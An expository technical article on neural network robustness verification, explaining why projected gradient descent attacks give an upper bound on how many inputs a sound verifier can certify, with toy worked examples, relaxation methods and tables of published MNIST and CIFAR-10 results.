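# Projected gradient descent attacks as an upper bound on how many inputs a sound robustness verifier can certify

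## Background: certifying and attacking a classifier

A robustness verifier tries to prove that no small change to an input alters a neural network's prediction, while an adversarial attack searches for such a change. If the attack finds one for an image, no sound verifier can certify that image, so the number of images on which the attack fails is an upper bound on the number that a verifier can certify. Researchers most often compute this bound with projected gradient descent (PGD), which moves the input step by step in the direction that most weakens the correct prediction.

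### Scores, perturbations and the margin

A classifier takes a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, computes a score for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. Each image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 input numbers, one brightness value per pixel, and belongs to one of ten classes. Most of the networks in this literature are ReLU networks, which alternate linear steps with rectified linear units (ReLUs). In a linear step, each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and adds a constant. A ReLU then replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged.

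Proving anything about "small changes" requires a definition of small. The usual choice is a perturbation ball, which contains all inputs within a distance ε of the original. Under the most common distance, the ℓ∞ norm, every pixel may change by up to ε independently of the others. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, ε = 0.1 lets each of the 784 pixels become lighter or darker by up to a tenth of the full range. The result must still be an image, so *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) intersects the ball with the set of valid inputs. A black pixel, which starts at 0, can then only get lighter, up to 0.1.

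Changes of this size can fool a network. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a handwritten eight whose ball at ε = 0.1 contains an image that a small network classifies as a two.

The margin measures how close an input comes to such a failure. Write f_i(x) for the score of class i on input x, and y for the correct class. The margin is

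h(x) = the smallest value of f_y(x) − f_i(x) over all wrong classes i.

Suppose a network gives an image of an eight a score of 5.1 for "eight", 3.4 for "three" and less than 3.4 for every other class. The margin is the correct class's score minus the highest other score, which here is 1.7. The prediction is correct while the margin is positive. A point in the ball around the image where the margin is zero or negative is called an adversarial example, or counterexample.

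An instance is one verification question. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) defines it by the network, the original input, its correct label and ε. Let m* be the smallest margin anywhere in the ball. If m* is positive, the instance is robust. Otherwise, the ball contains an adversarial example. Settling an instance therefore requires only the sign of m*.

### What a verifier can answer

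In the annual competition VNN-COMP, verifiers run on shared sets of instances under a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the possible results. A verifier can certify an instance by reporting that the property holds, report a violation, which it must back with a counterexample, or leave the instance open because it ran out of time, crashed or reached no conclusion. The competition's file format describes the counterexample rather than the desired property, so "unsat" means certified (no input satisfies the description) and "sat" means violated.

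A verifier is sound if it certifies an instance only when the instance has no adversarial example. A sound verifier may still certify few instances or none. For example, a program that always answers "unknown" is sound but useless.

Completeness is also desirable in a verifier. Given enough time, a complete verifier determines whether each instance is robust, while an incomplete one may leave a robust instance unsettled however long it runs. As Tjeng and colleagues point out, a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one. Unlike an incomplete verifier, though, it can settle more instances when given more time.

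Two entries in the 2026 competition show the difference between an incomplete verifier and an unsound one. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool, first searches for a counterexample with PGD and then tries a fast proof method. If neither succeeds, it returns "unknown", so it is incomplete, but its design is sound. SobolBox samples the ball, optimises from the most promising points to estimate the range of the network's outputs, and reports "unsat" if that range contains no violation. A range built from sampled points can be too narrow, so the tool's own description calls its "unsat" answers high-confidence but unsound.

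Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Exact verification is therefore NP-hard, and every known complete method can take exponential time in the worst case.

### How a verifier proves a lower bound

A verifier cannot check every point in the ball, because there are infinitely many. Instead, it computes a number L that is provably at most m*. If L is positive, m* is positive too, and the verifier can certify the instance. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) states explicitly that a negative L is inconclusive, since the true minimum may be negative or the bound may be too loose.

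A toy network with one input shows where the looseness comes from. Let the input be a number t, with original value 0 and ε = 1, so that t runs from −1 to 1. Let the margin be

h(t) = 0.6 − ReLU(t) + 2·ReLU(t − 0.5).

The margin is 0.6 up to t = 0, falls to 0.1 at t = 0.5 and rises back to 0.6 at t = 1. The minimum is therefore m* = 0.1, and because it is positive, the instance is robust. A verifier has to prove this without graphing the margin, because graphing is infeasible with 784 inputs.

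**Interval propagation.** The cheapest method sends a range of values through the network in place of a single value. At the input, each pixel has a range of ε on either side of its original value. For a linear layer with weights W and constants b, Gowal and colleagues describe the ranges by their centres μ and half-widths r, and compute the next layer's ranges as

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so one need only apply it to the two ends of each range. At the output, the lowest possible score of the correct class minus the highest possible score of a wrong class gives a lower bound on their difference. The smallest of these over all wrong classes is L. The computation costs about as much as running the network twice.

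However, interval propagation does not track how neurons depend on one another. In the toy network, the first ReLU ranges over [0, 1] and the second over [0, 0.5]. The worst combination of these values is 1 for the first and 0 for the second, which gives L = 0.6 − 1 + 0 = −0.4. No input produces that combination, because the first ReLU reaches 1 only at t = 1, where the second equals 0.5. Interval propagation cannot rule it out, so it fails to certify the instance even though the instance is robust.

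**The triangle relaxation.** A relaxation is an easier problem that contains every behaviour of the network, and usually some behaviours that the network does not have. Its minimum can therefore only lie at or below m*, so a positive minimum is still a proof. The best-known relaxation for ReLU networks comes from Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*. Take a ReLU with input z and output a, and suppose that interval propagation has shown that z lies between l and u. If l is at least zero, the ReLU just passes z through, and if u is at most zero, it always outputs zero. Neither case needs any relaxing. An unstable ReLU, one with l < 0 < u, has a bent graph, and Ehlers replaces the bend with three inequalities:

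- a ≥ 0
- a ≥ z
- a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The linear constraints that replace a ReLU enclose a triangle. Its lower two sides are the ReLU's graph, and its upper side is the straight line between the graph's end points. Because all the constraints are linear, a standard linear-programming solver can find the exact minimum of the relaxed problem for an ℓ∞ ball.

In the toy network, the first ReLU has l = −1 and u = 1, so the triangle relaxation allows outputs as high as (t + 1)/2. The relaxed minimum falls at t = 0.5, where the triangle allows an output of 0.75 although the real ReLU gives 0.5. The bound is L = 0.6 − 0.75 = −0.15, which improves on −0.4 but is still too low to certify the input. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) note in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that the triangle is the tightest convex relaxation of a single ReLU, but that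 this does not make it the tightest relaxation of the whole network. In the toy network, relaxing just two ReLUs separately already loosens the bound.

Solving a linear program for every instance is slow on large networks, so many verifiers use a coarser relaxation. CROWN, as Wang and colleagues summarise it, keeps the triangle's upper line but replaces the two lower sides with a single line a ≥ αz, with slope α between 0 and 1. With these two lines, a verifier can work backwards from the output, substituting one layer into the next, until it has a linear lower bound in terms of the input alone, whose minimum over the ball is easy to compute. The procedure runs well on graphics processors. Any α in that range gives a valid bound, so the verifier can tune α to make L as high as possible.

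When one relaxation is too loose, a verifier can use branch and bound, which splits the instance into smaller cases and bounds each separately. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019) showed in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* that several earlier verifiers, including Reluplex, were special cases of this scheme. The verifier can split the input region, which works for networks with few inputs, or split on an unstable ReLU, with one case where the ReLU's input is negative and another where it is not. The ReLU is linear in each case, so it needs no triangle relaxation. The verifier discards a case as soon as its lower bound is positive and keeps splitting the rest. It certifies the instance when no cases remain and stops early if it finds a counterexample.

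One split is enough for the toy network. For t < 0, both ReLUs output zero and the margin is 0.6. For t ≥ 0, the first ReLU outputs t, and relaxing the second gives a lower bound of 0.1 on the margin. Both bounds are positive, so the instance is certified, and the smaller bound equals m*.

Splitting on ReLUs makes a verifier complete if it solves the linear problem in each case exactly, because once it has split every unstable ReLU, the network is linear within each case and no looseness remains. However, n unstable ReLUs can produce up to 2ⁿ cases. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks on which Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex had 300 ReLUs each, and 2³⁰⁰ has 91 digits. Verification is still feasible for some networks because the worst case often doesn't occur. Tjeng and colleagues handled networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs, largely because a large share of those ReLUs were stable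 over the whole ball. For one MNIST classifier at ε = 0.1, they settled every test image, finding an adversarial example for 4.38% and proving the rest robust.

Combining fast bounds with splitting is still the leading approach. *Closing the Loop* (2026) reports that state-of-the-art verifiers combine the two to recover the completeness that bound propagation alone lacks. α,β-CROWN, which works this way, placed first in the 2026 competition.

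### How an attack bounds the same minimum from above

An attack also tries to find the smallest margin in the ball, but by testing individual points. Chiu and Zhang (2022), in *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations*, write attack and verification as one optimisation problem. For each wrong class, the problem is to minimise the correct class's score minus the wrong class's score over the ball, and m* is the smallest of these minima. PGD searches for points where this difference is small, while a verifier looks for a lower bound that holds across the whole ball.

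Whatever point x the attack tries, the smallest margin in the ball cannot exceed the margin at x. So for any valid lower bound L and any point x in the ball,

L ≤ m* ≤ h(x).

Even a random point gives a valid upper bound, and a good attack gives a tighter one. Bunel and colleagues use this fact within branch and bound, where a heuristic search is enough for the upper bound but the lower bound needs a proof.

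If L is positive, the instance is robust. If h(x) is zero or negative for some x that the attack tried, the instance is not robust and x is a counterexample. If L is zero or negative and every margin that the attack found is positive, the sign of m* is unknown, and a tighter bound or a better attack might determine it.

Changing the constant in the toy network from 0.6 to 0.4 lowers every margin by 0.2, so m* becomes −0.1 and no sound verifier can certify the instance, whatever relaxation it uses and however long it runs. An attack that tries t = 0.5 finds the margin of −0.1, which proves that the instance is not robust. But an attack that tries only −1, 0 and 1 finds a margin of 0.4 each time, so the network could easily seem safe. The adversarial examples all lie between t = 0.4 and t = 0.6, which is a tenth of the ball.

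Bunel and colleagues quote Edsger Dijkstra's remark about ordinary software that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". An attack is a test of this kind. It can prove that an adversarial example exists, and anyone can check the result by running the network on that one input. Only a verifier can prove that none exists, because that claim covers every point in the ball, including those that no attack has tried.

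Zhou and colleagues note that verifiers often run an attack such as PGD before attempting a proof, which takes more computation. If the attack succeeds on an instance, the verifier doesn't need to attempt the proof.

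## Why a successful attack rules out a certificate

A certificate is a guarantee that the margin is positive at every point in the perturbation ball, and a single adversarial example in the ball makes it false. A sound verifier never issues a false certificate, so it cannot certify an instance for which an attack has found an adversarial example.

This argument applies to any sound verifier, existing or future, regardless of how the attack found the adversarial example. PGD is useful here only because it finds adversarial examples far more often than guessing does.

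A failed attack does not prove that an input is robust unless the attack is guaranteed to find an adversarial example whenever one exists. PGD has no such guarantee. *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), points out that an attack with this guarantee would itself be a complete verifier.

### From one instance to a test set

For a test set, let V be the number of instances that a sound verifier certifies and R the number that are robust. Let U be the number that survive the attack, meaning the network classifies the original input correctly and the attack finds no adversarial example.

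Every certified instance is robust, because the verifier is sound, so V ≤ R. Every robust instance survives, because its ball contains nothing for the attack to find, so R ≤ U. Together,

V ≤ R ≤ U.

Images that the network misclassifies without any perturbation are in none of the three groups. Each image lies in its own ball, so a misclassified image is an adversarial example at distance zero.

In *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020) count the images on which a gradient-descent attack fails and report that count as "an upper bound on the number of verifiable images". For one MNIST network at ε = 0.026, they took the first 1,000 test images and discarded the misclassified ones. The attack failed on 842 of the rest, and the best of six verifiers certified 441, so the number of robust images is between 441 and 842.

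If V = U on the same instances, R must equal both. Every certified instance survives the attack, so if these two finite sets are the same size, they must be identical. Each instance is then either certified or successfully attacked, which settles its robustness as well as the total. Equal percentages from two different samples of images would not justify this conclusion.

Results from several tools can also be combined, because an instance is robust if any sound verifier certifies it and not robust if any attack succeeds. Pooling verifiers can therefore only raise V, and pooling attacks can only lower U.

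Whether a PGD result is a lower or an upper bound depends on what a paper counts. Tjeng and colleagues count errors, so they list their PGD results as a lower bound, while Tjandraatmadja and colleagues count verifiable images, so they list theirs as an upper bound.

| Quantity | A valid attack gives | A sound verifier gives |
|---|---|---|
| Robust instances, the most that any sound verifier can certify | upper bound (U) | lower bound (V) |
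| Smallest margin in the ball | upper bound | lower bound |
| Adversarial error, the share of the test set that is not robust | lower bound | upper bound |
| Distance from an input to its nearest adversarial example | upper bound | lower bound |

### What the gap consists of

Adding and subtracting R splits the gap into two parts:

U − V = (R − V) + (U − R)
= (robust instances not certified) + (non-robust instances the attack missed).

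Neither part can be negative, so a gap of zero means both are zero. A positive gap could come from a weak verifier, a weak attack or both. Distinguishing these cases requires knowing R as well as V and U, and R is usually unknown.

For a few small networks, however, a complete verifier has determined R. Tjeng and colleagues tested one of them, an MNIST network, at ε = 0.1 and found a true adversarial error of 9.74%. PGD had found errors on 9.03% of the test images, and the best earlier verifier had proved only that the error was at most 15.41%. On the 10,000 MNIST test images, that makes U = 9,097, R = 9,026 and V = 8,459. The gap of 638 images between U and V consists of 567 robust images that the earlier verifier failed to certify and 71 non-robust images that PGD missed, a split that can't be worked out from U and V alone.

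### A worked example

Consider a network with one input x and two classes. The correct class always scores 1.2, and the other class scores ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The margin is

h(x) = 1.2 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

At most one of the two ReLUs is above zero for any x, and their sum is |x|, so the margin is 1.2 − |x|. Let the original input be 0 and let every real number be a valid input. The ball then runs from −ε to ε, and the margin is smallest at its two ends, where it equals 1.2 − ε.

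Interval propagation gives each ReLU the range from 0 to ε and takes both at ε, so its lower bound is 1.2 − 2ε.

The triangle relaxation retains the link to x. Both ReLUs have inputs between −ε and ε, so the upper side of the triangle gives

ReLU(x) ≤ (x + ε)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (ε − x)/2.

When we add the two, x cancels and the sum is at most ε. The lower bound is 1.2 − ε, which equals the true minimum in this example.

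Three values of ε give three instances:

| ε | True minimum | Interval bound | Triangle bound | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.7 | both methods certify |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.4 | only the triangle relaxation certifies |
| 1.3 | −0.1 | −1.4 | −0.1 | not robust, so no sound method can certify |

Two of the three instances are robust, so R = 2. Interval propagation certifies one (V = 1) and the triangle relaxation certifies both (V = 2). U depends on the attack. An attack that reaches the ends of the ball, as PGD does here from any starting point except 0, finds the margin of −0.1 at ε = 1.3, so U = 2. A poor attack that tries only −0.5, 0 and 0.5 finds no negative margin, so U = 3.

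| Verifier | Attack | V | U | Gap | Robust but not certified | Missed by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | reaches the ends | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Triangle | reaches the ends | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Interval | poor | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Triangle | poor | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The gap is 1 in two of these rows, for different reasons. Interval propagation with the good attack has a gap because it fails to certify a robust instance. The triangle relaxation certifies every robust instance, and its gap with the poor attack comes from a non-robust instance that the attack missed.

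The example also shows why matching totals do not prove a verifier is sound. A faulty verifier that certified the instances at ε = 0.5 and ε = 1.3 would have V = 2, the same as R and the good attack's U, even though one of its certificates is false. Only an instance-by-instance comparison would reveal the error.

### When a certificate and an attack really conflict

A certificate and an adversarial example contradict each other only if they concern the same network. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues, for example, set small values in their convolutional networks to zero before running the verifiers based on linear programming, to avoid numerical problems. Strictly speaking, the resulting certificates apply to the altered networks, so an adversarial example for an original network might not refute them.

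The adversarial example must also lie in the ball that the certificate covers. An example found within ε = 0.1 refutes a certificate for ε = 0.2 in the same norm, but one found within 0.2 may lie outside the ball for 0.1. Different norms are harder to compare. The ℓ2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so tiny changes add up over many pixels. Changing every colour value in a 224-by-224 image by one step out of 255 produces an ℓ2 distance of about 1.5. This change is very small in the ℓ∞ norm, but it puts the image outside an ℓ2 ball of radius 1.

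Li and colleagues leave the boundary of the ball out of their definition, while Tjeng and colleagues include it. This choice can affect whether an instance is robust. At ε = 1.2, the example network's margin reaches zero only at the two end points, so the result depends on whether the ball includes them and whether a tie counts as an error.

The certificate and the attack must also refer to the same label. Some certificates guarantee only that the prediction stays the same throughout the ball, which can be true even for a misclassified image. V should therefore include only images that the network classifies correctly. The verifier and the attack must also use the same arithmetic, since rounding can change the sign of a margin close to zero.

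An attack that searches badly makes U too high, but U is still a valid upper bound. Counting invalid points as successes, such as images with pixels darker than black, is more harmful because it can push U below R, and sound verifiers may then appear to be wrong. It is worth checking that each reported point lies in the ball and running the network on it again.

### Certificates that hold only with a stated probability

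Some verifiers use random sampling and accept a small risk of error. Li and colleagues define a probabilistic verifier as one that, given any non-robust instance, declines to certify it with probability at least 1 − α, where α is a small number such as 0.001. The probability is over the verifier's own random draws, not the choice of image.

V ≤ R can now fail, but R ≤ U still holds because its proof does not involve the verifier. Of N test instances, N − R are not robust, and the verifier wrongly certifies each of these with probability at most α, so the expected number of false certificates is at most α(N − R). An adversarial example still proves that the certificate for that input is false, but it no longer proves that the method is broken.

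*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) uses sampling to tighten the relaxations behind verifiers such as CROWN. Its method, PT-LiRPA, runs the network on random points from the ball and records the lowest and highest input that each neuron receives. It then widens these ranges by a statistical correction and uses them to build the relaxation. Narrower ranges give tighter bounds, but a range that is too narrow can leave out values that the neuron can receive.

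In the example network at ε = 1.3, suppose the outermost sampled points are −1.15 and 1.15. Without the correction, the triangle relaxation built on that range gives a lower bound of 1.2 − 1.15 = 0.05, which would certify an instance that is not robust. Ten random points all fall within that range about 29% of the time. More samples make the error rarer, and the correction is meant to handle the remaining cases.

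PT-LiRPA has two guarantees, but only the stronger one supports a robustness certificate. The weaker one covers a chosen fraction of the ball, such as 99.9%, with a chosen probability. For one end of one neuron's range, about 4,600 samples are enough for 99.9% coverage with 99% probability. An instance can satisfy this guarantee and still not be robust, because its adversarial examples may all lie in the remaining 0.1%. With 784 pixels, the part of an ℓ∞ ball in which each pixel moves in a specified direction makes up only 2⁻⁷⁸⁴ of the volume. Random samples will practically never land there, but PGD can move directly toward it.

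The stronger guarantee covers the whole ball. If each neuron's range is wrong with probability at most 2p, then all m neurons' ranges are right with probability at least 1 − 2mp. This guarantee relies on an assumption from extreme-value theory about how the lowest and highest sampled values behave, so the stated confidence may not hold if that assumption is wrong.

The required p is also very small. One network Marzari and colleagues tested has about 45,000 nodes. If each node counts as a neuron, 99% overall confidence requires p to be about one in ten million. On a much smaller network, they found that their bounds became looser than those of a sound method once 1 − p rose above 0.995. The tight bounds they report on large networks are hard to reconcile with 99% confidence, so the 99% figure deserves some caution.

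They added PT-LiRPA to α,β-CROWN and ran both versions on instances from past verification competitions:

| Benchmark | Instances | Adversarial examples found | U | V, α,β-CROWN | V, with PT-LiRPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR_biasfield | 72 | 1 | 71 | 69 | 71 |
| TinyImageNet | 24 | 3 | 21 | 15 | 21 |

With a sound verifier, V = U would prove that every surviving instance is robust. Here, eight of the certificates rest on the probabilistic argument alone, so any of those instances could still have an undiscovered adversarial example. V ≤ U is weak evidence that the certificates are right, because PT-LiRPA runs PGD first and never certifies an instance on which its own attack has succeeded.

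### Attacking a smoothed classifier

Randomized smoothing also gives probabilistic certificates, but for a different classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with a base classifier f, usually a neural network. They use it to build a smoothed classifier g, which predicts whichever class f is most likely to return after random Gaussian noise has changed the input. If f returns that class with probability at least p, where p is above one half, then g's prediction stays the same within an ℓ2 distance of

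σΦ⁻¹(p),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is about 0.64.

Nobody can compute the probability exactly for a neural network, so the certification procedure estimates it. According to *Robust and Accurate* (2022), it uses one batch of noisy copies to identify the most likely class and a second to compute a lower bound on that class's probability, with confidence 1 − α. If the bound is not above one half, it abstains. Cohen and colleagues used α = 0.001 on 500 ImageNet photographs, so the expected number of false certificates was at most 0.5. One false certificate in such a run would not be surprising, but ten would point to a fault in the procedure or the code.

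The certificates are about g, so an attack has to fool g to refute them. Suppose that f takes a single input and is wrong only between 0.30 and 0.31. An attack that finds this interval has found an adversarial example for f. But with σ = 0.5, the noisy input lands in the interval less than 1% of the time, so g still predicts the correct class. g can also be wrong at a point even if f is right everywhere in the ball, because noise often carries an input well outside the ball. The number of images on which an attack on f fails is therefore not an upper bound on the number for which g can be certified. Linear classifiers with two classes are an exception, because smoothing leaves their predictions unchanged.

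*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) adapts PGD to attack the smoothed classifier g. The attack takes the probability that the base network assigns to the correct class, averages it over noisy copies of the input, and maximises the negative logarithm of that average. Taking the negative logarithm for each copy before averaging would instead search for an adversarial example of the base network that survives noise.

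Suppose that the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 on nine noisy copies and one in a million on the tenth. The alternative objective, the average of the ten negative logarithms, is 1.39, almost the same as if all ten probabilities were 0.25. But the average probability is 0.89 in the first case and 0.25 in the second, so the alternative objective barely distinguishes a confident smoothed prediction from one that is probably wrong. According to Salman and colleagues, it had already proved ineffective in the experiments by Cohen and colleagues.

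The adapted attack also has to estimate its gradients from noise samples. Salman and colleagues used up to 128 per step in their evaluations and found little benefit from more. Once the attack proposes a point, confirming that g is wrong there takes further sampling and a statistical test, because nobody can evaluate g exactly. So for smoothed classifiers, the upper bound U has its own error probability, in addition to V's.

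## How the bound is computed with PGD

For an ordinary network, unlike a smoothed one, a single run is enough to confirm an adversarial example. Computing the PGD bound U therefore only requires attacking each test image and counting the attacks that fail. The usual attack is PGD, which *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) credits to Madry and colleagues (2018).

### The procedure

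For each test image:

1. Run the network on the original image. If the margin is zero or negative, drop the image as misclassified.
2. Draw a random starting point in the perturbation ball.
3. Compute the margin at the current point. If it is zero or negative, save the point as an adversarial example and go to the next image.
4. Compute the gradient of a loss with respect to the input, take one step, and project the result back into the ball and the range of valid pixel values.
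5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for a fixed number of steps, testing the last point too.
6. Go back to step 2 for another restart, up to a fixed number. If every restart fails, the image survives.

U is the number of survivors.

The gradient measures how fast the loss changes as each pixel changes. Backpropagation, which also computes gradients during training, finds it for all pixels at once and takes as much compute as a few runs of the network. If the loss is the margin h, the attack steps against the gradient g = ∇h(x) to reduce the margin.

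The form of the step depends on the norm. For the ℓ∞ norm, the usual update is

x ← Π(x − η·sign(g)),

where η is the step size, sign(g) replaces each entry of the gradient with +1, −1 or 0, and Π is the projection. Every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by the full η, however small its gradient is, because the ℓ∞ norm lets all pixels change at once. Π then moves each pixel to the nearest value in its allowed range. A pixel that started at 0.95 with ε = 0.1 may take values from 0.85 to 1, so a step to 1.02 ends at 1.

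For the ℓ2 norm, the update uses the gradient's direction:

x ← Π(x − η·g/‖g‖₂).

Each step now has length η before projection. If the new point is a distance d > ε from the original, Π multiplies the displacement by ε/d. Clipping the pixels to the valid range afterwards keeps the point in the ball, because clipping never moves a pixel further from its original value. For a two-pixel image with gradient (0.3, −0.4) and η = 0.1, the ℓ∞ step is (−0.1, 0.1) and the ℓ2 step is (−0.06, 0.08).

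### Choosing the loss

Many attacks increase the cross-entropy loss instead of lowering the margin h directly. Cross-entropy is −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. With two classes it equals log(1 + e^(−h)), so raising it is equivalent to lowering the margin.

With three or more classes, the two losses can rank points differently, because cross-entropy adds up the contributions of all the wrong classes. Suppose the correct class scores 5 at two points. At the first point both wrong classes score 4, and at the second they score 4.5 and 0. The cross-entropy is 0.55 at the first point and 0.48 at the second, so an attack that maximises it would choose the first. But the second point is closer to a misclassification, because its margin is 0.5, compared with 1 at the first. Either loss gives a valid bound as long as step 3 tests the margin itself.

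The margin has its own weakness, because its gradient depends only on the wrong class that currently scores highest. For example, in a network with one input t between −1 and 1, the correct class might lead class A by 0.5 − 0.3t and class B by 0.9 + t. An attack that starts at t = 0 increases t, because class A scores higher than class B there, and it stops at t = 1 with a margin of 0.2. The adversarial examples are near t = −1, where class B wins by 0.1.

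A targeted attack avoids this by choosing one wrong class in advance and lowering only the correct class's lead over it. In this example, an attack that targets class B moves left and succeeds. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sets up a separate minimisation problem for each wrong class, or nine per image on a ten-class dataset. An image survives a full set of targeted attacks only if all nine fail. Targeting only the runner-up, the wrong class with the highest score on the original image, takes less computation. Wang and colleagues do this when they compare PGD's upper bounds on the margin with a verifier's lower bounds.

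### A run on the example network

The network from the previous section has the margin

h(x) = 1.2 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = 1.2 − |x|.

With the original input at 0 and ε = 1.3, the adversarial examples are the points where |x| is at least 1.2.

An attack that starts at the original input, x = 0, never moves. Both ReLUs bend there, and their contributions to the gradient cancel regardless of the slope the software assigns at the bend. After any number of steps, the attack still reports a margin of 1.2, the highest in the ball.

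From x = 0.1 the gradient is −1, so each sign step of 0.3 moves the point to the right:

| Step | x | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 1.3 | −0.1 |

With a limit of three steps the attack fails and the instance counts towards U. With a limit of four it succeeds.

The step size η times the number of steps T limits how far a PGD run can move. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) proves this for the ℓ2 case. Each step before projection has length η, or zero if the gradient is zero, and projecting onto a convex set never lengthens a move, so T steps cover at most Tη. The same limit applies to each pixel under sign steps. A run can cross an ℓ∞ ball from one side to the other only if Tη is at least 2ε.

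Restarts can help when the steps cover too little distance. Three steps of 0.3 cover 0.9, so on the example network they succeed from any starting point at least 0.3 away from zero. A uniformly random start falls closer than that 23% of the time, and the chance that five independent starts all do is below 0.1%. Restarts help much less when the attack succeeds from very few starting points. If it succeeds from only one in 10,000, a hundred restarts find an adversarial example about 1% of the time.

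Steps can also be too large. The non-robust version of the toy network from the background section has the margin 0.4 − ReLU(t) + 2·ReLU(t − 0.5). Its adversarial examples lie between t = 0.4 and t = 0.6. Starting from 0.05, an attack with steps of 0.1 reaches 0.45 on the fourth step and succeeds. With steps of 0.3, the attack moves to 0.35, then 0.65, and keeps alternating between these two points, where the margin is 0.05. The fast gradient sign method, the one-step attack that *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* contrasts with PGD, takes a single step of size ε. Here it ends at the edge of the ball, t = 1, where the margin is 0.4.

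The toy network's margin is flat for all t below zero, so half of all random starting points have a zero gradient, and PGD fails from them no matter how many steps it takes. From the other half, PGD with a step size of 0.1 succeeds within four steps. The probability that ten random restarts all fail is therefore 1 in 1,024.

### Attack budgets in published work

To compute the upper bounds they report with the verifiers' scores, Tjandraatmadja and colleagues ran PGD on the correctly classified images among the first 1,000 of each test set. They used 20 steps, a learning rate of 0.01 and 100 random starting points per image, or 10 starting points for two of the convolutional networks. They then checked whether each resulting point was a valid adversarial example.

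They describe the attack as a standard implementation of gradient descent, which leaves open whether each step used the gradient itself or only its sign. If they used the sign, 20 steps of 0.01 could move a pixel at most 0.2 from its starting point. That is more than enough to cross the ball at ε = 0.026, which is 0.052 wide. But one MNIST network in their set has ε = 0.3, where even a black pixel, which can only get brighter, has a range of 0.3. If they used the raw gradient, how far a pixel could move depended on the size of each network's gradients.

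A year later, Wang and colleagues published PGD bounds for the same networks, values of ε and 1,000 images. The last row of the table below is for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes.

| Network | ε | Restarts, Tjandraatmadja and colleagues | U, Tjandraatmadja and colleagues | U, Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6×100 | 0.026 | 100 | 842 | 842 |
| MNIST, 9×100 | 0.026 | 100 | 820 | 820 |
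| MNIST, 6×200 | 0.015 | 100 | 901 | 901 |
| MNIST, 9×200 | 0.015 | 100 | 911 | 911 |
| MNIST, ConvSmall | 0.12 | 100 | 746 | 732 |
| MNIST, ConvBig | 0.3 | 10 | 831 | 804 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvSmall | 2/255 | 10 | 482 | 481 |

The earlier and later bounds are identical for the four fully connected networks, perhaps because Wang and colleagues reused the earlier figures. The later bound is lower on all three convolutional networks. The largest drop, 27 images, is on the network with ε = 0.3, where a reach of 0.2 and only 10 restarts would limit the first attack most. At least 27 of the 831 images that survived that attack must therefore have adversarial examples.

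The number of PGD steps and restarts still varies widely. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) evaluates robustness with 20 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy loss and three random restarts, keeping the worst result for each image. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses 200 steps and four restarts on a related problem, where PGD gives a lower bound on how far the outputs of two networks can differ and a verifier gives the upper bound.

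| Work | Steps | Restarts | Gradient steps per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Geometry Is Not Robustness* | 20 | 3 | 60 |
| Tjandraatmadja and colleagues, two networks | 20 | 10 | 200 |
| *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* | 200 | 4 | 800 |
| Tjandraatmadja and colleagues, five networks | 20 | 100 | 2,000 |

The last column measures the computation each attack takes, which does not by itself determine the attack's strength. An attack that takes 200 steps from each of four starting points can find adversarial examples that one taking 20 steps from each of 100 starting points misses, and the reverse is also possible.

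*Geometry Is Not Robustness* justifies its 20 steps by noting that the loss stopped rising before the limit. This is a sensible check on the number of steps, but it can't show that the attack found the worst point in the ball. On the example network, for instance, the run from x = 0 levels off immediately at the largest margin in the ball. It is more informative to check whether U still falls with more restarts or a different loss.

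### Why more effort can only lower the bound

Running a second attack on the images that survived the first can remove images from the set of survivors, but it cannot put any back, because an adversarial example remains one whatever later attacks find. U therefore falls or stays the same, but it never drops below R.

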